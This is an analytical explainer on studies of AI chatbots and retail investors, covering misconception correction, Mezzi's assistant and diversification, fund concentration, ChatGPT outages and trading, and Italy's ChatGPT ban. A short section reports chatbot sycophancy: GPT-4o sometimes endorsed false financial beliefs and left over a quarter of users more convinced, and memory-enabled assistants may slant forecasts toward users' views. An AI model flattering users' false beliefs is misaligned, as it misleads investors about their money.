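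In the first study, people also discussed a neutral statement with no right answer, because any conversation might soften a strong opinion. Belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in the neutral statement, or about 18 points more after adjusting for how strongly people had held each belief at the start. The change was still there ten days later among the people who came back. On average they moved to about zero, so they typically came to doubt the misconception rather than reject it.

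The second study tested whether the instruction to correct people mattered. It randomly divided 785 people into four groups, with these results for the 721 who remained after exclusions:

| What people did | Change in belief, compared with the unrelated task | Became more convinced |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to a chatbot told to correct them | −49 points | About 8% |
| Used a chatbot told only to discuss the belief | +2 points | 27.6% |
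| Wrote out their own reasons | +1 point | About 20% |
| Unrelated task (defining financial terms) | 0 | 10.8% |

Only the 49-point fall, about a quarter of the 200-point scale, is statistically different from zero. "Became more convinced" means moving at least 5 points further toward the misconception, which the researchers call entrenchment.

The chatbot that only discussed the belief had almost no effect on how strongly people held it on average, but it left more than a quarter of them more convinced, so others must have become less convinced. GPT-4o's inconsistency probably contributed to this split. When the researchers asked it to rate each misconception five times, its average ratings showed agreement with several of them, and on some topics its answers switched between agreement and disagreement. The chatbot may therefore have supported some participants' false beliefs.

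The 49-point effect probably overstates how much the instruction itself helped. Only the corrective chatbot held a conversation of several turns, so the groups differed in the amount of discussion as well as its aim. The researchers also excluded 24% of the people in the corrective group, partly for straying off topic, but only 1% of those in the discussion group. If none of the excluded people would have changed their minds, the effect would fall to about 37 points, which is still large.

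People also rated the same statement before and after talking to an obviously disapproving chatbot, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The studies did not check whether anyone invested differently afterwards.

It is also hard to call this learning because the researchers knew which beliefs were false and gave the chatbot good arguments against them. A chatbot can also talk people into a bad choice, as in the fund experiment, and they may find it hard to tell whether they are being corrected or misled. A better test of learning would be whether people can apply the corrected idea to a new case, such as two funds they haven't seen.

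### Matching the answer to the person's knowledge

The least financially sophisticated participants were the easiest to correct. In the first study, those who rated themselves below average in sophistication shifted their beliefs about 23 points further than those who rated themselves above average and started with equally strong beliefs. They also generally found the chatbot more credible. This makes correct advice more helpful to them and wrong advice more dangerous, particularly since less sophisticated investors are also more likely to ask chatbots for recommendations.

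In the third study, Ross and colleagues varied how advanced the chatbot's answers were. One group got answers that matched how they rated their own financial knowledge, and the other groups got answers at least three levels above or below that rating.

| Level of the answers | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Well below the person's level | About 26 points |
| Matched | 54 points |
| Well above the person's level | About 67 points |

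The difference between matched and more advanced answers could easily be due to chance. People who got answers below their level found the chatbot less competent and less convincing, and were less likely to change their minds. A knowledgeable investor who is told what a share is may reasonably doubt that the chatbot can teach them anything.

But part of this pattern comes from who could be in each group. Only people high on the scale could get answers three levels below their own, and only people low on it could get answers three levels above. So the people who received overly simple answers were the more sophisticated ones, a group that was also harder to persuade in the first study. The 23-point gap in that study could account for more than half of the 41 points between the top and bottom rows.

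Exclusions were again uneven. Only 44% of the people with matched answers remained in the analysis, compared with 71% and 80% in the other groups. Answers that are too simple probably put people off, but the size of the effect is uncertain. An investor can avoid the problem by telling the chatbot what they already know.

Models newer than GPT-4o may recognise these misconceptions more reliably and support them less often. If so, the 27.6% figure is the one most likely to have changed. The fund experiment used a newer model, which still persuaded people.

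### When the chatbot agrees too much

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what users believe because they believe it, can look a lot like good personal advice. A chatbot should recommend fewer shares to an investor who says "I can't stand losing money", but it should disagree if they say "My employer's shares are safer than an index fund", which is a factual claim and almost certainly false. Both statements express the investor's own views, and a model that has learned to adapt to its users may adapt to both.

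The chatbot that only discussed misconceptions may have flattered people, but the experiment can't establish this. GPT-4o sometimes agreed with the false statements even when no user had expressed an opinion, so some of its support for them was probably plain error. To isolate flattery, researchers would have to ask the same question on behalf of people with opposite opinions and check whether the answers change to match.

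Thaler and Wang (2026), in *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, have registered a similar experiment about politics instead of money. Participants tell an AI interviewer their political views, then predict future events with an AI assistant's help. Some of the assistants have a memory feature that lets them read the interview. Thaler and Wang will measure whether those assistants' predictions lean toward what the participant already believes, how this affects the participant's own beliefs, and how much participants would pay for the memory feature.

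Chatbots increasingly store details about their users, and one that remembers an investor's enthusiasm for a company might forecast its next results more optimistically. If people will pay more for an assistant that favours their views, providers will have a reason to sell them one. Investors can reduce the chance of a slanted answer by asking about a share in a new chat, with memory switched off, and without revealing whether they own it.

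*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) found that investors who started using an AI assistant shifted their purchases from individual shares toward index funds. This counts against a possibility the paper raises, that chatbots do neither harm nor good because they flatter investors by approving whatever they already planned to do.

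## What happens to investors' portfolios?

Baldinger had records of investors' trades as well as their conversations, so she could show that they moved toward index funds. Surveys are a poor substitute for such records. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, 19% reported losing more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice, according to PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026). That group could include people who bought a good index fund just before the market fell. People also can't reliably report what they would have bought if they had never asked a chatbot.

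Account records fix the memory problem but not the second one, which is that people who use a chatbot differ in other ways from people who don't, so comparing their portfolios doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect. A person who decides to get serious about retirement may start asking a chatbot questions and buying index funds in the same month, without either causing the other, which would make chatbots look better than they are. A keen day trader may start using one to find more shares to trade, which would make chatbots look worse than they are.

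Random assignment would solve this. Gorodnichenko and Heil used it for advice on household spending, and a broker could do the same by giving an assistant to a randomly chosen half of its customers. Baldinger didn't have random assignment, so she used two other comparisons.

### The data

The records come from Mezzi, a US wealth management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Arpit Gupta, Baldinger's supervisor at New York University, writes in *Your Portfolio on AI* (2026) that they contain about 70,000 pairs of prompts and answers. They also cover several years of trades and holdings in all the accounts an investor linked, including retirement accounts and accounts at other firms. With only one account, a researcher could see someone buy an index fund and miss the individual stocks they bought elsewhere.

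Investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of prompts, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of answers. When the investor hadn't named a share or ticker symbol, about 90% of the assistant's buy recommendations were for funds. The assistant was therefore doing more than approving what investors already wanted.

When an answer recommended a purchase, investors made it within ten trading days (about two weeks) 36% of the time. That rate is high for financial advice, but it overstates the advice's effect because some of these investors would have bought anyway. Someone who asks whether now is a good time to buy a fund is probably already inclined to buy it.

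### Comparing earlier and later adopters

Mezzi's customers started using the assistant at different dates, which makes a better comparison possible. The method is called staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose one group adopts the assistant in March and another hasn't adopted it yet. These invented figures show index funds as a percentage of each group's purchases:

| | Before March | From March | Change |
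|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted in March | 33% | 42% | +9 points |
| Had not yet adopted | 36% | 38% | +2 points |

The second group's 2 points reflect whatever was affecting everyone, such as nervousness about the market. Subtracting them from the first group's 9 leaves an estimated effect of 7 points. The groups can start at different levels because the calculation uses only the changes. The researcher repeats this for people who adopted in other months and averages the results.

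Baldinger found that adoption raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. Gupta puts this increase at about 23% of the average before adoption, so the index fund share of new purchases rose from roughly 33% to 41%. The increase appeared in the month of adoption and lasted at least nine months. The purchases also had lower fees, and their idiosyncratic volatility (price swings specific to a company) fell by 11% to 14%.

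The method assumes that, without the assistant, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Baldinger partly checked this by looking at the months before adoption, and found no sign that adopters were already drifting toward index funds. But this check can't detect a sudden change in attitude that coincides with adoption. Someone who gets serious about retirement in March, then downloads the app and buys an index fund that same week, looks the same in the data as someone the assistant persuaded.

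### The month the instructions changed

Mezzi then did something that no customer had chosen. In December 2025 it rewrote the assistant's system prompt to encourage recommendations of specific tickers, and in January 2026 it reversed the change. Gupta reports what happened to the answers and the purchases:

| | Answers recommending a specific ticker to buy | Funds' share of purchases |
|---|---|---|
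| Before the change | 18% | |
| New instructions | 33% | Rose 8 points |
| After the reversal | 6% | Fell 8 points |

This is much harder to explain by the customers' own motives, because people who had just become interested in index funds would have no reason to lose interest when Mezzi edited a hidden instruction.

The test has its own weaknesses. It ran only briefly around the new year, when many Americans trade for tax reasons or pay into retirement accounts, so part of the swing could be seasonal. Purchases also didn't closely track recommendations. Recommendations ended far below their starting level, but the funds' share of purchases only fell back to where it began. Still, a seasonal pattern could explain the swing only if it happened to rise and fall when the recommendations did. Together with the comparison of adopters, the test makes a convincing case that the assistant changed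 what people bought.

The new instructions encouraged the model to name tickers, and the tickers it tended to name were funds. With a model that tended to recommend fashionable technology companies, the same edit might have moved customers' money into those instead. Baldinger makes a similar point in *7万次对话实证研究* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中金在线. She says her paper is mainly about how persuasive the models are, not how beneficial, and warns that a change of model or provider could lead to worse results for investors.

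### What return loss measures

To judge whether the new portfolios were better, Baldinger used return loss, which is the expected return an investor gives up, at a given level of risk, by not diversifying:

return loss = (market's reward per point of volatility × portfolio's volatility) − portfolio's expected excess return

Suppose the whole market has an expected return of 0.4 points above cash for each point of volatility. An investor's portfolio has a volatility of 25% and an expected return 7 points above cash. A position in the whole market with the same volatility would have an expected return 0.4 × 25 = 10 points above cash, so the investor is giving up 3 points of expected return a year.

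The 7 points are a model estimate, because expected returns can't be observed. In the standard model, investors earn extra return only for risk they share with the whole market, because they could remove the rest by diversifying. If the portfolio's correlation with the market is 0.7, its expected return is 0.4 × 0.7 × 25 = 7 points above cash.

The next table applies this to someone who splits their share portfolio between an index fund and one company. The market's volatility is 18%, and the company moves with the market but also has 30% volatility of its own.

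| Part held in the one company | Volatility | Return loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 0.1 points |
| 20% | 19.0% | 0.4 points |
| 40% | 21.6% | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 23.4% | 2.2 points |
| All | 35.0% | 6.8 points |

For the 50% row, the volatility is √(18² + 15²) = 23.4%, and the loss is 0.4 × (23.4 − 18) = 2.2 points.

The loss from holding a single company's stock grows much faster than the size of the holding. Moving a tenth of the portfolio out of the company reduces the loss by about 0.7 percentage points for an investor with half their money in it, but by only 0.3 points for one with a fifth. This helps explain why, in Baldinger's results, adopting the assistant reduced return loss by 43 basis points on average but by 101 basis points for less diversified portfolios.

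### How much are 43 basis points worth?

An improvement of 43 basis points is worth $86 a year on $20,000 and $4,300 a year on $1 million. That is a big effect for a single piece of software, and Gupta compares it to the gap between investors who are good with numbers and those who aren't.

Eliminating the return loss does not by itself raise an investor's expected return. If the investor with 25% volatility swaps their shares for an index fund with the same exposure to the market, their expected return stays at 7 points above cash and their volatility falls to 17.5%. To get a higher expected return, they would have to take on more market risk.

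The size of the gain also depends on the assumed reward for risk. The equity share formula earlier used a 5-point excess return and 18% volatility, which is about 0.28 points of excess return per point of volatility instead of 0.4. At that ratio, every loss in the table would be about 30% smaller.

A more serious question is how a 7.6-point change in purchases could affect whole portfolios so much. In the simplified example, someone with 30% to 50% of their shares in one company would have to move 6 to 9 points of the whole share portfolio to save 43 basis points. New purchases are usually a small part of an established portfolio, so changing less than a tenth of them wouldn't quickly produce a shift that large. Mezzi's customers probably also sold some of their concentrated holdings, or traded a large part of their portfolios.

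Selling is more expensive than redirecting new money. In *Mezzi CEO Says AI Wealth Advice Is Driving Real Investment Decisions* (Prior, 2026), Mezzi's chief executive, Manish Jain, mentions customers who had held Apple or Google for 15 years. Suppose a customer has $20,000 in shares outside a retirement account, half of it in one such company, and 90% of that holding is profit. Selling $2,000 of the holding at a 15% tax rate would cost $270 in tax. The sale would reduce return loss by about $144 a year, so it would pay for itself in roughly two years. It would still be worthwhile, but an assistant ought to mention the tax.

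Return loss is also based on expected returns, not on what the investors went on to earn. Jain told Prior that the recommendations "led to a roughly 15% improvement in risk adjusted returns", which sounds like a record of profits, but Baldinger's estimate is not one. In a year when Apple beat the market, a customer who had sold Apple shares to buy an index fund would earn less and still have a lower return loss. Expected return is the better measure here because one year of realised returns is mostly luck. It assumes that the customers have no talent for picking shares, which is a safe assumption about most people but wrong for the few who do.

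### Would other investors get the same benefit?

Mezzi's customers are not typical retail investors. Most are between 40 and 70 with a net worth above $1 million, according to Prior. They also chose a platform that promises help with their whole portfolio, and then chose to use its assistant. Comparing earlier with later adopters accounts for some of the differences between users and non-users on Mezzi, but it can't show how a 24-year-old with a trading app would respond to an assistant.

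Mezzi's position was also unusual because, according to Jain, it is a fiduciary, with a legal duty to advise in the client's best interest. The firm has a commercial interest in a study showing that its product works. Baldinger discloses that she was an unpaid contractor for Mezzi, which supplied the data, and that she has no financial interest in the company.

The assistant's access to account data probably mattered most. Gupta reports that investors were much more likely to follow answers that drew on their own holdings, for example by explaining that a fund would balance a large position in one company. Other personal information, such as the investor's life or preferences, had no detectable effect. This part of the evidence is only correlational. Someone who asks a detailed question about their own portfolio gets a more personal answer and may also be more willing to act.

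If the link is causal, a chatbot without access to the user's investments will be less persuasive, whether its advice is good or bad. ChatGPT can now read linked investment accounts and Claude cannot, so ChatGPT could change people's portfolios more than Claude does, even when the two give similar advice.

Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected daily stock recommendations from several models for *AI Managed Household Portfolios*. The recommended portfolios were undiversified and favoured large companies, stocks that had recently risen and stocks that were expensive relative to the company's accounting value. Media attention to a company was the main influence on the models' choices. The portfolios earned no statistically significant abnormal returns, whether the simulated investor held them or kept trading.

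This is consistent with Baldinger's 90% figure, which applies to investors who had not mentioned a share. The wording of the request affects the result, as it did in the earlier tests of portfolios.

### One fund gets half the recommendations

Much of the money went into one fund, the Vanguard Total Stock Market ETF (VTI). It made up 54% of the assistant's recommendations, although it has only 16% of the assets in its category. VTI is an exchange-traded fund, which investors can buy and sell like a share, and it holds nearly the whole US stock market.

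For a single investor, this kind of concentration is mostly harmless, because VTI spreads the money over thousands of companies at very low cost. VTI's main drawback is that it holds no foreign companies, so someone who owns nothing else has the home bias found in earlier portfolio tests. Vanguard gains business, while equally cheap rival funds lose out for no reason that matters to the investor.

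The 54% is far above the 7% of GPT-5.2's answers that mentioned Vanguard's products in the lifetime simulation. But the 7% is a share of all answers, including the many that named no product, so the models behind the two figures may favor Vanguard's products to a similar degree.

Gupta thinks the preference probably comes from Reddit, where a large community of "Bogleheads", named after Vanguard's founder John Bogle, promotes cheap index funds. If so, investors have benefited by luck. Choukhmane warns in 中金在线 that many companies may try to get material about themselves into training data over the next few years, which could change the quality of the advice. Companies could gain a lot by influencing a model that gives half its recommendations to one fund.

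Regulators also worry that investors who get the same advice will trade in the same direction at the same time, though *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) notes that evidence of this is still scarce.

### Overconfidence and trading too much

A chatbot can improve what people buy and still make them trade too often. After a fluent conversation about a company's margins, an investor may feel they understand the company better than others do, even though the share price already reflected everything in the conversation. Economists call this overconfidence, and it cost investors money long before chatbots existed. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), Brad Barber and Terrance Odean examined 66,465 household accounts at a US discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%.

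An older kind of automated advice had mixed effects. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi studied customers of an Indian brokerage who adopted a tool that proposed better-balanced portfolios. Customers who had held only a few stocks became better diversified, much like Baldinger's investors. Those who already held many stocks mostly just traded more.

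The evidence on chatbots and trading comes mainly from market-wide data rather than individual accounts. Hirshleifer and colleagues studied AI use on investment forums, including WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for risky bets. AI adoption tended to rise after surges in retail buying, and was followed by higher trading volume, greater volatility and more lottery-like returns. This order suggests that excitement about a share leads people both to use AI and to trade, so it's hard to say how much of the later trading the AI caused. CUHK Business School similarly reports that when people ask a Chinese chatbot many questions about a share, trading in that share is often heavy too.

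*The Double-Edged Mind*, a working paper from the SAFE institute in Frankfurt, reports more hopeful results from a randomised online experiment. The 374 participants made investment decisions for real payments, with a chatbot, a search engine or no extra source of information. Those with the chatbot were significantly more likely to enter the stock market and to stay in it. But according to the paper's subtitle, chatbots also strengthen confirmation-seeking, the habit of looking for information that supports what one already believes.

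Getting people to invest in shares could benefit them more than anything Baldinger measured. Under the earlier assumptions, someone with a risk aversion of 4 should hold 39% in shares. Holding none is about as harmful as a fee of nearly 1% a year, which is more than twice the average gain of 43 basis points for Mezzi's customers. But this assumes that new investors buy a broad fund and hold it. Someone who instead buys shares in a single company, and then keeps asking a chatbot for reasons to believe in it, could easily end up worse off than if they had stayed in cash.

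## What ChatGPT outages reveal about reliance

Baldinger could match conversations to trades, but only for one platform's mostly wealthy customers. Nobody has such records for the whole market. Researchers do know when ChatGPT was down, and they can use those outages to study reliance without seeing anyone's account.

If ChatGPT fails during trading hours, the stock exchange stays open, companies keep publishing news and brokers keep taking orders, but investors can't ask ChatGPT about any of it. If they trade less until it comes back, some of them were probably using it to trade, even if they wouldn't have said so in a survey. An outage also affects keen and reluctant users at the same time, so people's decisions to start using ChatGPT can't explain the change.

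The weakness, compared with a proper experiment, is that researchers can't choose when outages happen or arrange more of them.

### Turning an outage into an experiment

Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, used OpenAI's public incident reports to identify full outages that overlapped with US trading hours, 9:30 to 16:00 in New York. There were 21 in 2023 and 2024. They took up between 16 minutes of trading time and a whole trading day each, and together covered about 35 hours.

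One ChatGPT outage began at 12:41 on 20 March 2023 and lasted past the market's close, leaving 40 five-minute intervals to study. For each share, He compared trading in those intervals with trading at the same times on the previous five trading days, leaving out 15 March because ChatGPT had also failed that day. Matching by clock time matters because trading is usually much heavier near the open and the close than at lunchtime.

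Trading records don't include the buyer's name, so the next step is to identify retail trades by their prices. US brokers often send retail investors' orders to firms that fill them away from the exchange, at a price a fraction of a cent better than the public quote. A trade at $20.098, just below a whole cent, is therefore probably a retail purchase, and a trade at $20.092, just above one, is probably a retail sale.

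Barber and colleagues (2024) tested this rule by placing 85,000 trades of their own. It recognised only 35% of them and confused buying with selling in 28% of those. They proposed a better way to tell buying from selling, but He describes the original rule. The errors matter less for counting trades than for measuring whether investors are buying or selling.

After dropping shares with little retail activity and intervals with fewer than ten retail trades, He had nearly 1.6 million intervals from 2,340 companies. That number makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because all the intervals in one outage share the same day's news. The useful sample size is closer to 21.

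The last step is a placebo test, in which the researcher repeats the analysis as if each outage had happened a day earlier. If the method works, the pretend outages should have no effect.

### How much did trading fall?

*Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that share trading fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. The study covered eight outages between February and August 2023 and looked at trading by all investors, not only retail ones. *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong) reports that the outages lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours, and that Cheng, Lin and Zhao searched the news to make sure that no other services had failed at the same time.

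The size of the fall is less clear because two accounts from Singapore Management University, where the team did the research, give different figures. Chong puts it at roughly 10% of average volume, and Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts it at roughly 6%.

Trading fell markedly about half an hour after an outage began, rather than immediately. Chong presents this delay as a sign that people weren't using ChatGPT to place orders directly. The delay makes sense if they were using it for research. Someone who got an answer just before the outage would still place their order, so trading would fall only once people couldn't research their next trades.

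The fall was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage. It was also larger for companies with more "transient" institutional owners, professional investors who buy and sell often. Institutions cut their trading more than retail investors did, so part of what these outages reveal is professionals' reliance on ChatGPT. (Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, used outages to study hedge funds' returns.)

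In He's study, the volume of shares traded by retail investors alone fell by 5.6%, and their number of trades fell by 6.3%. Both results are statistically significant, but the usual margin of error puts the fall in volume anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The two studies also aren't independent. He's list includes eleven outages from the months that Cheng and colleagues covered, so the studies probably share most of their events.

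The placebo test is less reassuring than its lack of statistical significance suggests. When He moved each outage back a day, the estimated drops were still 2.4% in retail volume and 3.6% in the number of trades, about half the size of the real estimates.

A likely reason is that the method compares each outage with only a handful of earlier days, so anything unusual about those days distorts the estimated effect of the outage. The comparison days for 20 March 2023 were in the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when markets were in turmoil. Those for the outage on the afternoon of 26 December 2024 included 18 December, when a Federal Reserve interest rate announcement at 2 p.m. sent the S&P 500 down about 3% by the close. The day after Christmas would have been quieter than that with or without ChatGPT. He removed outages that coincided with certain economic announcements, but he did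 not remove comparison days that did. With only 21 outages, such accidents may not cancel out as they mostly would over hundreds.

Other problems could make the estimate too small. If an outage reduced a share's retail trades in an interval from twelve to eight, the ten-trade minimum would exclude that interval and hide the drop. A busy news day might also overload ChatGPT, so that it failed just when people were trading more than usual. But the causes He could identify, for 11 of the 21 outages, were problems such as software bugs and power failures, which have no plausible link to the stock market.

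The fall in trading is probably real, since two teams found it and it was largest where investors had news to interpret. But the 5.6% estimate of its size is much more precise than the evidence supports.

### From missing trades to investors

It is tempting to conclude that about 6% of retail investors rely on ChatGPT. But the fall in trades depends on two unknown numbers:

fall in trades = share of trades that involve ChatGPT × share of those that don't happen without it

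Very different combinations give the same answer:

| Trades that involve ChatGPT | Of those, trades that don't happen in an outage | Fall in trades |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 100% | 6% |
| 15% | 40% | 6% |
| 50% | 12% | 6% |

A 6% fall in trading during outages could mean that a small group can't trade without ChatGPT, or that half of all trades involve it but most people carry on when it is unavailable. The outage studies can't distinguish between these cases, so the fall is compatible with the survey by Blankespoor and colleagues, in which nearly half of investors had used generative AI but only about 15% used it weekly.

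Without account records, the number of missing trades also doesn't show how many investors would have placed them, because a day trader who places 50 orders counts as much as 50 people who place one each.

Some of those trades may only have been delayed. An investor who wants ChatGPT's summary of a company's results before buying might wait until the afternoon and then buy. Trading would then fall during the outage, even though the investor ended up with the same shares. If such delays are common, trading should rise above its usual level once the service returns.

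Switching has the opposite effect, because someone who moves to Gemini or Claude during an outage keeps trading, and the outage studies count them as not relying on AI. He therefore treats the estimates as a lower limit on the effect of AI in general.

A study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic (2026), described by LeCompte in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, can address whether investors switch to another chatbot when one fails. It covers outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025, and separates severe failures at one provider from failures at several. If investors switch, outages should have a larger effect when several chatbots are down at once. The study examines how share prices respond to news on the day, rather than trading volume, and concentrates on outages that lasted past the market's close, which left investors less chance to catch up before the end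 of the day.

All of these designs are best at detecting fast decisions. A person who asks ChatGPT about their pension on Sunday and buys a fund on Wednesday won't be affected by an outage on Tuesday. The data in He's study also cover only ordinary company shares, which leaves out exchange-traded funds such as VTI, which dominated the assistant's recommendations to Baldinger's investors. So the 5.6% mostly reflects people who trade individual shares during the day. They are a minority of those who use chatbots for financial advice, and probably not the ones with the most at stake.

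### Better-informed investors or a herd?

The fall in volume doesn't show whether the missing trades were good ones, so researchers look at prices. Cheng et al. and He both found that each trade moved prices less during outages and that volatility fell, but they draw almost opposite conclusions from this.

The disagreement is partly about dealers, the firms that stand ready to trade with anyone. A dealer might offer to buy a share at $20.00 and sell it at $20.02. The 2-cent gap, called the bid-ask spread, is the dealer's income. But a dealer who sells to someone with better information loses money when the price rises, so dealers widen the spread when they suspect that informed traders are in the market. If those traders depend on ChatGPT, an outage stops them from trading, and dealers can narrow the spread.

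Cheng and colleagues interpret the evidence this way. Cheng, Lin and Zhao's 2024 working paper of the same title also reports narrower spreads during outages. Ecker and colleagues found that use of the Chinese AI platform was associated with more informed trading and lower liquidity, meaning shares were harder to trade cheaply.

On this view, AI makes trading a little more expensive but prices more accurate. To test the claim about accuracy, the 2024 paper used the fall in each company's trading during outages to measure how much its investors relied on AI. The share prices of companies with more AI-assisted trading reflected more information in the long run. That is encouraging, but a measure based on eight outages is noisy, and companies whose investors use ChatGPT heavily may differ in other ways.

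He suspects herding, or investors trading in the same direction, which the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England, among others, have warned about. Investors normally make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If they all ask the same chatbot and get similar answers, their mistakes add up and push the price too far, and the price has to reverse later. If this happens to many shares at once, diversification can't remove the risk.

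These are some of He's results. The t-value is the estimate divided by its standard error, and an estimate is usually considered statistically significant if its t-value is above about 2 or below about -2.

| | Change during outages | t-value |
|---|---|---|
| How one-sided retail trading was | No clear change | 1.36 |
| Swings between net buying and net selling | Up about 1% | 2.92 |
| How closely a share's price followed its industry | Down | −1.76 |
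| How closely it followed the market | Down | −1.96 |
| Price movement explained by one common factor, whole market | 17.0% to 11.4% | −3.09 |
| Retail order imbalance explained by one common factor, whole market | 3.2% to 3.0% | −0.73 |
| Market-level volatility | Down 27.5% | −2.92 |

The first row is the most direct test of herding. If ChatGPT made investors trade in the same direction, their orders should have become less one-sided during outages. They didn't, and the estimate shows a slight increase in one-sidedness.

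He relies instead on the second row, arguing that retail orders swing less when investors share a common source. But a drop in the number of trades would by itself make the swings bigger, just as ten coin tosses tend to stray further from an even split, in percentage terms, than a hundred do. If every trade were an independent coin toss, 6.3% fewer trades would increase the swings by about 3%, which is more than the increase He found. Real trades aren't coin tosses, so the effect would be smaller, but it could explain much of the result.

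The finding that investors disagreed more during outages has a similar problem. The measures of disagreement are based on trading volume, and the main one subtracts market-wide turnover from a share's retail turnover. If the market figure includes institutions, and they cut their trading more than retail investors did, as they did in the study by Cheng and colleagues, the measure rises even if nobody has changed their mind.

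The results on prices moving together are mixed. The two rows on how closely a share followed its industry and the market are only weakly significant. The common factor gives a much clearer result for prices, but prices also move together when big news affects every company, and some of the comparison days had plenty of such news. Retail orders give more direct evidence of herding. Within industries, the share of orders explained by a common factor fell from 2.5% to 1.5%, which is a strong result. Across the whole market it barely changed, and only market-wide herding would make the risk impossible to diversify away.

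The fall in market-level volatility is too large to be convincing. Retail investors account for a minority of US share trading, and the outages reduced their trades by about 6%. Even if institutions also traded less, it is hard to see how that could cut volatility across the entire market by more than a quarter. Turmoil on the comparison days is a simpler explanation for at least part of the fall.

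He attributes the narrower spreads to retail investors going back to betting against recent price moves, which makes it easier for anyone in a hurry to trade the other way. Retail investors did trade against overnight moves about six times as strongly during outages, but their responses to the previous day's return and to returns earlier in the week did not detectably change.

### Did prices overshoot?

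Herding does lasting damage only if it pushes prices to the wrong level. He's evidence of such mispricing comes from price movements after heavy retail selling. Normally the price kept falling for about 15 minutes, then more than recovered over three to five days, as if the sellers had pushed it too low. This pattern weakened during ChatGPT outages.

But the change is significant only by a looser standard than usual at six of the seven time horizons, which ranged from five minutes to five days, and it is not significant at the seventh. The placebo test, on days with no outage, also produced a weakly significant result at five days. The result is statistically stronger when the analysis removes selling that recent orders and price moves can explain, with a t-value of 2.79 at three days.

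The results for buying point the other way. He reports that outages had no significant effect on buying, but his results include a significant one, also at three days, with a t-value of −2.79. Returns after heavy retail buying were worse during outages than when ChatGPT was available. Taken at face value, the two results suggest that ChatGPT made people worse at selling and better at buying. With this many tests, one or both may well be due to chance.

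A study by Anne Chang and colleagues gives stronger evidence that retail investors follow a common signal. It measured how closely trading matched "AI sentiment", the model's reading of whether news was good or bad. According to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), retail trading began to match AI sentiment almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and matched it less closely during outages. Short sellers had been trading in line with AI sentiment since long before the release, which suggests that professionals already had similar tools.

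Following the same signal isn't harmful if the signal is right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested this in a simulated market for one asset by replacing traders who bought and sold at random with language models. The more models took part, the more closely the price tracked the asset's true value. But random traders are easy to improve on, and the benefit depended on the models sharing accurate information.

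Both readings could also be true at different times. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a theory in which the first users of AI make prices more accurate, but as more people join, their shared errors start to outweigh the benefit. The study found that prices took longer to absorb information during outages, and that the gains in accuracy peaked about ten and a half months after ChatGPT's launch, around October 2023. All eight outages in the study by Cheng and colleagues came before that peak, but so did 14 of the 21 in He's study, so timing can't explain much of the disagreement.

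### Italy's month without ChatGPT

ChatGPT went down on the afternoon of 20 March 2023 after OpenAI found a flaw that let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. The incident led Italy's data protection authority to ban the service on 31 March, and OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses until 28 April.

The ban is more useful to researchers than an outage because it lasted four weeks, too long for most investors to wait it out, and because the rest of Europe kept ChatGPT, which provides a comparison on the same days. The ban also came without warning.

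*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared financial analysts in Italy with analysts elsewhere who covered the same companies, all located by the country codes of their office phone numbers. Those in Italy issued fewer profit forecasts during the ban. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), also found that forecasts became less accurate and that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements. The stronger reactions suggest that investors had worked out less in advance.

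Spreads on Italian shares widened, most of all for companies with few institutional investors, analysts and foreign shareholders. These companies' share prices depend most on local investors doing their own research.

In the US outages, by contrast, spreads narrowed. The length of the interruption may explain the difference. When ChatGPT is down for an hour or two, the best-informed investors stop trading, so dealers face less risk of trading against them. Over a month, everyone gets less analysis, and anyone who still has good information gains a bigger advantage. The ban may also have widened spreads by creating uncertainty, which makes dealers cautious, even if it didn't affect investors' research. Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could help with most lost about 9% of their value compared with less exposed ones, and nobody knew how long the ban would last.

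Account records from the ban give more direct evidence about retail investors. Even-Tov and colleagues (2025), whose study He summarises, found that the ban made investors' holdings more correlated and their portfolios more volatile, but did not affect their risk-adjusted returns. If the higher correlation means that each person's shares moved together more, people diversified less well without ChatGPT, which fits Baldinger's finding that investors diversified better with an assistant. This doesn't directly contradict He, because individuals can hold better-balanced portfolios while all trading on the same days. A chatbot can therefore reduce each investor's risk even if it adds to the market's.

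Italians could also get round the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, and many programmers did. Bertomeu and colleagues think employees of large companies would have found this harder because of their firms' network security. Retail investors at home didn't face that obstacle, so estimates of the ban's effects on them could be too low.

### Do the 2023 results still apply?

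Half of the outage time in He's study came from January to March 2023, when ChatGPT was less than four months old. It couldn't search the web then, so users had to paste in the day's news. It's possible, but a little hard to believe, that such a limited tool already accounted for 6% of retail trading.

He cites estimates that ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after launch and 700 million weekly users by mid-2025. If outages reduce trading because investors rely on ChatGPT, trading should have fallen much more during the late 2024 outages than during those in early 2023. Comparing the two periods would be a good test of the approach, although the 2024 outages total less than eight hours.

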